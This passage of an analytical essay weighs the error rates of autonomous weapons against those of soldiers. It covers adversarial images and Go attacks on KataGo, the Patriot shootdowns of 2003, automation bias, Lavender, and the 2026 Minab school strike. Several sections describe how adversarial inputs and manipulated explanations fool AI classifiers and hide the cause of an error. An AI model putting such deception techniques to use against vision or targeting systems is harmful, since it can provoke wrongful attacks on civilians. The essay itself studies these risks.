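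Vision software has also become much better at recognising ordinary objects since the turtle experiment, but the Go results suggest that this does not necessarily make it harder to deceive. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues still listed image classifiers and large language models among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. Training a classifier on altered images helps somewhat, according to Wang and colleagues, but it takes a lot of computing. Several studies have found transformers modestly harder to fool than older image networks, but others dispute this.

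Outside games, a network that is harder to fool can also be less accurate on ordinary inputs, a trade-off that Go programs do not face. An army might then have to accept more mistakes in ordinary conditions to get fewer under deception, and a test that measured only ordinary accuracy would wrongly favour the machine that is easier to fool.

The American military has known about the problem since at least 2019, when DARPA started a programme to develop defences against deceptive inputs. Systems have become harder to deceive where engineers have worked on defences. But the experiments give no reason to think that general improvements in software will close the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance, so a target-recognition system from 2026 would need its own tests with painted vehicles, decoys and views from above.

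### Showing the same pictures to people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that image alterations that misled many different vision models also influenced how people classified the images. The people saw each image so briefly that they made mistakes even on unaltered ones.

The short display made small effects easier to measure. It also left the brain little time to re-examine the picture, which probably made human vision work more like a simple neural network. A soldier who glimpses someone at a window is closer to this situation than a drone operator who watches a house for three hours.

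Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a 2023 study, which Google DeepMind (2024) summarised. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and said which looked more like a named object, such as a cat, even though neither showed one. More than half the time, they chose the version that machines had mistaken for that object, which suggests that the alterations also influenced people.

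The effect was small. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the study, one of the researchers put it at 2 to 3 per cent when no pixel's brightness changed by more than two steps on a 255-step scale, so people made the choice the alteration favoured roughly 52 or 53 times in 100 instead of 50. Larger alterations had a stronger effect.

Amoroso and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that human vision is completely immune to such alterations, but the practical difference they describe seems real. The participants leaned slightly towards one answer when they had to choose, without believing that a vase was a cat, whereas the classifier called the turtle a rifle from every angle. The experiments measured different things, so their results are not numerically comparable, but a slight lean in a forced choice is much less serious than mistaking a harmless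 object for a weapon and shooting at it.

The comparison is still unfair to machines in one way, because researchers designed these pictures to fool networks and then showed them to people. A test that began with tricks meant to fool people, such as disguises, false radio messages or a sudden noise that makes a frightened soldier shoot, might favour machines.

Human vision might also have worse weaknesses than these experiments found. The attackers in Go discovered their tricks by playing a copy of KataGo a huge number of times, but researchers can't copy a soldier's brain and show it millions of pictures to find the one that most reliably makes him shoot. An enemy can't do this either, so the same difficulty protects soldiers in combat. Soldiers also learn during a fight, whereas KataGo kept losing to the same trick until its developer retrained it.

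### From the laboratory to the battlefield

How much an enemy knows about the weapon affects how well these results transfer to war. The researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy could do the same with a weapon built on publicly available software, or perhaps with a drone captured intact, but not with a system he had never seen. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other.

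Secrecy and differences between units could therefore protect an army against many tricks that a computer finds, but they offer less protection once a person understands the trick. The Go expert beat one of those two programs himself, even when it searched far more than it needs to outplay people. Other players have since used the encirclement against several other programs.

An enemy would also need computing power, unlike the Marines, who used only a box and some branches. Training the second attacker took the equivalent of one data-centre chip running for about 2,200 days, or 300 chips running for about a week. A government could easily afford that, but a small armed group might not be able to.

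Distance and weather mostly make machines harder to deceive. The turtle kept its false label as the camera moved around it, but an object of that size might be only a few pixels in a drone's image from several hundred metres up, with no visible pattern. A pattern for a vehicle would have to be large and work despite mud, shadow and rain. But poor conditions also make ordinary recognition harder, and a machine working from a blurred image may err with less deception.

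Adding sensors can also help. Suppose a decoy fools a weapon's camera 60 per cent of the time and its heat sensor 20 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, a weapon that fires only when both agree will attack the decoy 12 per cent of the time. An enemy who knows about both sensors will try to build a decoy that fools both at once, and then the failures will no longer be independent. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes hiding easier, because a real tank escapes if it fools either one.

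The attacker's share of wins against the Go program KataGo fell from 97 to 72 per cent as the program searched more. A loitering munition about to dive has seconds rather than an hour for extra computation. Staying in the air to look again from another angle may be a good use of those seconds, although it would not have helped with the turtle, which was misclassified from many angles.

After a strike, investigators may find it hard to see that somebody deceived the machine. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment with software that explains its own classifications. Researchers altered a picture of a truck on a road, and the software still labelled it a truck but attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind it. An enemy who could manipulate explanations this way might keep engineers from finding the real cause of an error.

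Soldiers and machines have almost never faced the same deception in a military trial, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The Go experiments come closest, since amateurs and KataGo played the same attacker. The amateurs did better, but the attacker had trained against KataGo and not against them. None of these experiments measures how often an enemy can provoke soldiers and weapons into wrongful attacks or how often he would try, and the earlier break-even calculation requires both figures.

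A fair trial would give one team the same time and money to deceive a platoon as to deceive the software. In some runs the team would try to hide real vehicles, and in others it would try to provoke attacks on farmers, buses and decoys beside houses. The soldiers and the software would see the same scenes, each with the sensors they would have in war, and the testers would count missed targets and wrongful attacks separately. The testers would then let the soldiers and the software learn from their mistakes and repeat the trial, because a trick that works only once is much less dangerous than one that keeps working.

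## Average error, rare large failures and the number of attacks

A trial that showed soldiers and machines the same scenes, including deceptive ones, would produce an error rate for each. But the number of deaths also depends on how many attacks the army makes. The harm may also depend on whether the errors are spread over a year or all happen in one night.

### One flaw in every copy

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than weapons under human control even if they fail less often. He leaves law and morality aside and assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions. He is concerned about its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before someone stops it. This depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the range and the time people need to notice the failure and react.

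Scharre compares weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. The HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is a loitering munition that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the software began to mistake civilian radars for military ones, a HARM would hit a civilian radar only if one happened to be near the intended target. A Harpy would have far more time and space to find one. Scharre also imagines an autonomous drone with several missiles, which could hit one wrong radar after another until it ran out of missiles. All three weapons would have the same error rate per radar examined.

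The danger grows with the size of the fleet, because every copy runs the same software. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. People vary more than copies of a program do. Scharre accepts that one person's mistake can kill many, but thinks it "extremely unlikely that thousands of humans across the battlefield" will make the same mistake in the same way.

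Scharre doubts that testing can remove every such flaw. Even rigorous testing has left between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate it would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of conditions to find the errors that are not. Scharre draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off the next.

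### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose machines carry out 1,000 engagements, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a wrongful attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the errors are linked. Links between errors change how far the actual number tends to fall from 10. Statisticians measure this spread by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For n engagements, an error probability p and a correlation ρ between any two engagements,

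variance = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first part, n·p(1 − p), is the variance when errors are independent. The bracket accounts for correlation between errors, since each engagement has n − 1 others that may go wrong along with it. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the variance from 9.9 to about 4,955 (9.9 × 500.5) and the standard deviation from about 3 to about 70.

| Invented case, 1,000 engagements | Error rate | Correlation | Expected wrongful attacks | Standard deviation |
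|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, independent errors | 2% | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Soldiers, weakly linked errors | 2% | 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| Machines, independent errors | 1% | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Machines, weakly linked errors | 1% | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines, strongly linked errors | 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 70 |

A hidden fault could produce the strong correlation in the last row. In 98 of every 100 campaigns, the fault stays dormant and the machines make no errors. In the other two, something triggers it and half of all engagements go wrong, causing about 500 wrongful attacks in each campaign. The average across all 100 campaigns is about 10 wrongful attacks per campaign. If errors were independent with the same average, fewer than one campaign in 500 would have more than 20.

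These machines would do better than the soldiers on average and in 98 campaigns out of 100. An army that used them in ten campaigns would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, so a good record in past wars is weak evidence against a rare shared failure. A correlation of 0.5 is an extreme assumption, but even 0.01 more than triples the machines' standard deviation.

### When the spread matters

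If every wrongful attack did the same harm regardless of the others, it would not matter whether the attacks were spread out or concentrated in rare large failures. Each civilian would face the same risk, and the same number would die in the long run.

But harm can grow faster than the number of errors. A neighbouring state might accept an apology for one stray strike but treat 500 in a night as the start of a war. A village can recover from losing one family but may never recover from losing most of them. In such cases, two campaigns with 500 wrongful attacks each do more damage than 100 campaigns with 10 each, although the total is 1,000 either way.

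Linked errors are less dangerous than independent ones if a single error is enough to cause a disaster. With independent errors, at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements is almost certain, whereas the dormant fault leaves a 98 per cent chance of none. This matters most for nuclear weapons, where how often a system fails at all is more important than how its failures cluster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

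The harm from a shared fault also depends heavily on whether people have time to stop the weapons. If the army reviewed the results after the first 20 engagements and halted the machines when many attacks were wrongful, the machines would make about 10 wrongful attacks in each of the two bad campaigns instead of 500. The average over all 100 campaigns would fall from 10 to 0.2. Halting machines with independent errors would not bring the same gain, because their early errors would not be a sign that later ones would be more frequent. A shared fault is therefore easier to contain than scattered errors if the army notices it early, but much more dangerous if all 1,000 engagements are over before anyone checks. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it when it would do the most harm.

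Scharre bases his warning about speed on the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the fall worse by reacting to one another. Programs from rival firms can therefore fail together without sharing any code. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but if two armies' machines started shooting at each other, there would be no regulator to stop them.

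### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computer classify approaching aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong:

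- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered the many types in use worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado's flight path met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query.
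- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a study of the shootdowns for the Army, describes how this precaution failed. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher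 fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which, by Hawley's account, it had found while searching for the nonexistent missile.

In between, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft. He destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, so 18 per cent were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the same two accidents with 41,000 coalition flights, or about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

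Both ways of counting are correct. The first gives the share of launches that were mistakes, and the second shows how a very unlikely failure can still happen twice in a month. Scharre points out that officials might think a weapon safe if tests showed only a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. In two million encounters, that would mean 200 such attacks.

The Board also judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged did any damage. Its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

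The case is mixed evidence about autonomous weapons. A crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and only the launch that hit the F/A-18 was automatic. There were also only two shootdowns, which Scharre credits to people halting the system once they saw that something was wrong. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado error many times. That is plausible, since friendly aircraft had to keep flying past the batteries, but it is still a guess.

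### Armies also fail together

Scharre's contrast between identical machines and varied people overstates how independently soldiers err. If headquarters wrongly tells every unit that insurgents are using ambulances, soldiers who have never met may fire on ambulances on the same day. They may also follow the same unlawful order, or the same doctrine under which any man with a shovel counts as a bomb-layer.

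The Army had taught the Patriot crews, for example, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, as Hawley reports from the official inquiries. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on another shared weakness. Training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills that officers needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had deteriorated.

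Soldiers' errors are therefore somewhat correlated, and the table shows how much even a weak correlation can widen the spread. Replacing soldiers with machines would not remove most of these links, because the machines' target profiles would be based on the same intelligence and doctrine. The machines would also share any software faults. They would avoid one kind of shared human failure, in which anger spreads through a unit and soldiers join a massacre because their comrades have started one. Otherwise, their errors would probably be more closely linked than soldiers' errors.

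### Correcting the fault once for all

The Patriot's history partly supports the reply that engineers can repair every copy at once. In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced that it had already improved the system by changing hardware, software and tactics.

The Army's tests had shown before the war that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had properly fixed the electronic query system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script.

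The shootdowns in 2003 ended after the second accident, when the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval. The units launched nothing more during the invasion. Hawley adds that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. An army that relied on one type of autonomous weapon for much of its fighting might be unable to switch it off during a battle, even after discovering that it was killing the wrong people.

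Some organisations control rare failures well. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many countries could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

He is also sceptical of official estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The loss of *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later suggests the engineers were closer. The officials who would apply Heller's relational test may be as optimistic as those managers.

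### Fewer errors per attack, more attacks

The number of wrongful attacks is the error rate multiplied by the number of attacks. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 2 per cent are wrongful, they make 20 wrongful attacks. Machines with half that error rate would make 10 in the same number of attacks. But if the army attacks three times as often because it has the machines, the total is 30, which is 50 per cent more than with soldiers. At half the soldiers' error rate, machines make more wrongful attacks than soldiers would have if the army more than doubles its attacks.

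Armies have reasons to attack more often with autonomous weapons. Commanders leave many lawful targets alone because reaching them would endanger soldiers or occupy an expensive aircraft. A cheap machine with nobody on board makes more of those targets worth attacking, and one officer can launch many machines.

More attacks do not always mean more deaths. Small drones might replace large bombs, for example. If 20 wrongful bombings kill six people each and 30 wrongful drone strikes kill two each, the bombings kill 120 people and the drone strikes kill 60. More attacks might also end a war sooner. A fair comparison would therefore count all the civilians who die while an army achieves the same military result.

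Heller's relational test cannot detect this problem because it compares soldiers and machines in a given combat situation. A machine could pass the test in every attack, and the total number of wrongful attacks could still rise, because soldiers would never have made most of the machine's attacks. The rule of proportionality has a similar limit. It applies to each attack separately, so an army could triple its strikes and the civilian deaths it expects to cause without breaking the rule.

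### Wars that soldiers would not have fought

Autonomous weapons might also increase the number of wars. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection. Noel Sharkey makes it by pointing to soldiers coming home in body bags, which he says have been a major restraint on American military action since Vietnam. Heller cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies on voters' reluctance to kill foreign civilians. They found that support in two Western countries for military action fell as the number of these deaths rose, even when the civilians belonged to another religion.

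Suppose that a war fought by soldiers kills 20,000 people, including 1,000 victims of wrongful attacks and 2,000 of the attacker's own troops. If machines replaced all those troops and halved the deaths from wrongful attacks, the war would kill 17,500. If such wars then became only about 14 per cent more frequent, the saving would disappear. These figures are invented, but most people who die in a war may be lawful targets or victims of lawful attacks, and a lower rate of wrongful attacks would not save them.

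Heller replies that most modern weapons share this effect, citing high-altitude bombing, remotely piloted drones, rocket artillery and even sniper rifles. Anyone who wants to keep war difficult to wage would have to persuade states to give up most of the weapons they have developed over the past century.

He also objects that a ban would require soldiers to risk their lives so that political leaders hesitate to go to war. If the leaders went to war anyway, the soldiers would suffer the consequences. A ban would also apply to a country such as Ukraine, which did not choose its war.

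The point about Ukraine is strong, since there is no reason to discourage a country under attack from fighting. The comparison with other weapons is weaker, because states can restrict one weapon without restricting every weapon with the same drawback. It does show that the objection applies to other weapons too, and that someone who relies on it alone should explain why states should ban autonomous weapons and keep bombers. Heller himself ends his 2023 article with the fear that humane war fought by machines could become "endless war", a phrase he takes from Samuel Moyn.

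### Counting all the consequences

The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, who helped develop the argument about deceptive inputs, thinks that defenders of autonomous weapons count too few consequences. In *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he calls for "wide consequentialist reasons", which cover effects on peace and stability as well as on the battlefield. Arkin's case is narrow in this sense because it concerns how robots and soldiers behave once the fighting has started.

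Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, give the example of a swarm of machines that attacks infrastructure with nobody in it, which might never kill a civilian and still endanger international peace. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* describes one way this could happen. Small, stealthy or very low-flying machines are hard to detect, so they create new possibilities for surprise attack. A government that believes these machines threaten its nuclear weapons or the systems that control them has a reason to strike first in a crisis. An arms race would make this worse, because each side would have to plan for the other's machines as well as its own.

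Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that consequences alone will not justify banning every lethal autonomous weapon, since some pose no serious threat to overall human welfare. They therefore put moral duties and rights first, and use these to justify a ban on autonomous weapons that kill people. They judge the rest by their consequences. They would allow some defensive systems that attack only objects and would restrict any weapon that threatens stability, whether or not it kills anyone.

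*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) accepts that security worries show a need for regulation but denies that they justify a ban. Forecasts of arms races and easier wars are uncertain, and nobody knows how many wars autonomous weapons would cause. This uncertainty also weakens the claim that the weapons will save lives overall, since that depends on how many wars there will be.

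Regulation could deal with some of these dangers more easily than others. A limit on how many copies of a weapon may operate before people review the results would reduce the damage from a fault they all share, but it would do much less to stop a government from starting a war because none of its own soldiers would die in it.

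## Soldiers and machines working together as the real alternative

Heller's test requires an army to compare its soldiers with a machine that would replace them. But much of the AI that armies now use to find targets is decision-support software, which leaves the decision to attack to a person. Some critics therefore regard "human or machine" as a false choice. If an officer using software makes fewer wrongful attacks than either would alone, showing that a machine outperforms an unaided soldier does not justify letting the machine attack by itself.

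### Errors that people and software make together

Bo argues against Heller that the real alternative is soldiers and machines working together. She notes that many states plan to combine people and machines, and that official policy now describes such teams as the "default approach" to military AI. In her view, the useful question is how well particular combinations work.

People shape the software long before anyone uses it, partly through their assumptions about how fighters behave. In one of Bo's examples, regularly changing phone numbers is one of the signs used to class someone as a combatant. A man who keeps changing phones because he is fleeing the fighting could then look like a fighter, because the rule is flawed even when the software applies it correctly.

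The software also shapes what people do by determining which targets an officer sees and what information comes with them. Bo cites Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who contrast "centaur" warfare, in which a person directs several robots, with "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs several people. She also cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier flaws in the system made it inevitable. For example, an officer makes a forced error by approving a strike on a barracks when the screen doesn't show that half of the building is now a clinic.

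Bo concludes that comparing human errors with machine errors has limited use. She is right that when soldiers and software carry out a strike together, nobody can say what percentage of the fault was the software's. But an army can still count the wrongful attacks that soldiers alone, software alone, and soldiers with software would make in the same scenarios. Doctors test drug combinations this way, without working out how much each drug contributed to each recovery. Her argument therefore adds a third option to Heller's comparison but doesn't make comparison impossible.

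Soldiers and machines cannot always make each decision together. A sailor has no time to check each shot from a ship's close-in gun, and a drone pilot cannot check a target after jamming has cut the radio link. In those cases people can contribute only beforehand, by limiting where the weapon operates and what it may attack. The difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is also small. As Bo points out, both can match sensor data against target profiles, and an army could turn some decision-support systems into autonomous weapons by no longer requiring a person's approval.

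### When a second check helps

The best reason to combine people and machines is that they err differently, so each could catch the other's mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues want a human operator as a fail-safe because altered images that fool a network seldom fool a person. Software can compare thousands of photographs without losing concentration.

An army could reduce mistaken attacks on civilian objects by attacking only when both the software and an officer identify an object as a military target. If each would mistake 10 per cent of civilian objects for military targets, and their errors are independent, both will misidentify only 1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

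The general formula is

chance that both are wrong = chance that the software is wrong × chance that the officer is wrong when the software is wrong.

The second figure on the right could be higher or lower than 10 per cent. It is zero if the software's mistakes all come from painted patterns that any person would see through, and the pair then makes no wrongful attacks. It is 100 per cent if the officer errs whenever the software does, and the pair is then no better than the software alone.

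Automation bias pushes the figure upwards. Let b be the share of cases in which the officer accepts the software's answer without checking it. In the rest, the officer judges independently. The chance that both are wrong is then

0.1 × [b + (1 − b) × 0.1].

The officer's check also has a drawback. If the software and the officer would each wrongly reject 10 per cent of lawful targets, and either can prevent an attack, the army misses more of those targets when the officer checks properly.

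| Cases the officer accepts without checking | Civilian objects attacked | Lawful targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

An army that measures success by the number of military targets it hits could therefore mistake an inattentive officer for an efficient one.

Even an officer who checks every case cannot correct an error in information that the officer and the software both use. If 4 of the 10 percentage points in each one's error rate come from the same outdated records, both will be wrong about the same 4 per cent of civilian objects. On the other 96 per cent, each errs 6.25 per cent of the time, so independent errors coincide in about 0.4 per cent of all cases. Together they attack about 4.4 per cent of civilian objects, more than four times the rate for fully independent checkers. Adding more officers who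 consult the same records could not bring the rate below 4 per cent.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's answers too readily. As Keating (2026) explains in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, people also overlook signs of trouble that the system has not flagged. For example, a guard may ignore a noise because the motion detector is silent.

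People can also trust a machine too little. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied too much on its computer, but the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from its own. Telling officers to be more sceptical would prevent some errors and cause others. They need to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, which usually requires evidence from another source.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, poor intelligence officers failed to ask where their data came from or to explain how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

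Keating adds that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but people account for a larger share of those that remain. That does not by itself mean automation has made people worse. In an invented case, a headquarters makes 100 errors a year, 50 of them human. After it installs new software, it makes 20, of which 15 are human. The human share has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, although people now make far fewer mistakes. To show that automation has damaged their judgement, researchers would have to compare how people handle the same cases with and without it.

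An experiment could test whether officers are biased toward accepting advice by showing the same images to three groups of them. One group would receive no advice, another correct advice, and the third advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. If the officers given wrong advice made many more mistakes than those given none, the difference would measure their bias.

An army could also plant known errors among an officer's daily cases, much as software inserts pictures of fake weapons into airport X-rays to test screeners. If the officer in the calculation approved 55 of 100 planted errors, b would be about 50 per cent. Unlike a rule that "a person must approve every strike", this test would indicate how much protection the officer provides.

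Such tests matter more as software improves. An officer whose software errs once in 1,000 cases may go weeks without finding a mistake, and it is hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. The software could still be worth using because it errs so rarely, but the army could not count on the officer to catch the remaining errors.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender, the software that reportedly listed suspected militants for Israeli officers in Gaza, is the most cited example of human review that did little. Bo quotes a source who told the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions. The source would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to Keating, *+972* also reported evidence that Lavender made errors up to 10 per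 cent of the time.

These details come from journalism about a secret system, not from published tests. The error rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant, or that Lavender misclassified one in ten of all the people it examined. In the second case, most of the people it marked might be civilians, because militants are a small part of the population.

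Under the first meaning, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each person can approve 180 in an hour, about 18 of them by mistake. Confirming that a target is male will catch the error if Lavender has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a male shopkeeper whose phone records happen to resemble a militant's. The check is almost useless for the errors that matter most, so the final error rate would remain close to Lavender's own.

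If the account is accurate, calling this automation bias understates the responsibility of the people who organised the work. The term suggests that an officer could have checked properly but trusted the machine instead, when even a sceptical officer could not investigate a man's life in 20 seconds. Whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough gave up most of the protection a human check could provide.

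Bo argues that the potential for error is even greater here than with autonomous weapons, because of the speed, scale and general climate of risk. This seems wrong if it means that an officer's brief glance adds errors, since a weapon working from the same list would make the same mistakes without it. A more convincing version is that having an officer approve targets, however hastily, may lead an army to use software that it would never allow to attack alone. The human check could then increase wrongful attacks overall, even though it stops a few.

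### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in the country's south. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

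The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Air Force Times reports that by 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

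#### Who fired, and why at a school

In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission found that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

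The mission also concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the building, which rules out a missile that missed the base next door. This does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was failures in checking the target, including the use of outdated intelligence.

American officials have described similar failures, mostly anonymously. The US intelligence apparently identified the site as part of the naval base. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a Decoder article summarising a Los Angeles Times story, reports that investigators found an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people who needed the analyst's note did not read it. They also found that the relevant computer systems did not exchange information. The New York Times (2026)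 adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may explain why nobody had updated the record.

The most damaging claim is that, in the weeks or months before the war, senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this claim to three sources who spoke to CNN. The sources said that the officers ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike. The claim rests on anonymous testimony but is consistent with the mission's findings.

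#### What the Maven system did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and helps staff plan strikes. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in Iran. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target.

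Accounts of the school strike differ in emphasis. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was not speaking for the inquiry.

Both claims could be true, because Maven could have recommended the site based on data that described a naval base, and an officer could have approved the strike for the same reason. Semafor reports that reviewers with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. This is the shared-record problem from the calculation, in which a careful second reader repeats the first reader's mistake.

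It is therefore more useful to ask what would have prevented the strike than to divide the blame between people and AI.

| Reported failure | What might have prevented the strike |
|---|---|
| The target record was years out of date | A comparison of old and new satellite images, by a person or by software |
| An analyst's note did not reach the targeting staff | A connection between the two computer systems |
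| Commanders ignored warnings about old data | A commander willing to wait, or a rule against striking until someone had checked the record |

Better software could plausibly have corrected the first two failures. The third is a harder case for defenders of automation, because people had already warned the commanders. They might have ignored a computer's warning too. Software that blocked the strike until someone rechecked the site would have been more effective, but the same commanders would have had to accept that delay.

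#### An inquiry that nobody can read

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. An official said the delay was partly because the mistakes went back years and involved several layers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also draws on CNN, reports that by early July nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike.

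CNN's sources said that Central Command restricted what investigators had learned to a few officers, even though commanders who were still launching strikes might have used it. If so, the secrecy kept the public from learning whether Maven was at fault and kept other officers from finding out which of their own records might contain the same kind of error.

### The Chinese ship

A third case ended without casualties. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an American intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on CNN in September that the intelligence report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

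The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Military aircraft were already in the air. In one source's opinion, the incident almost started a war.

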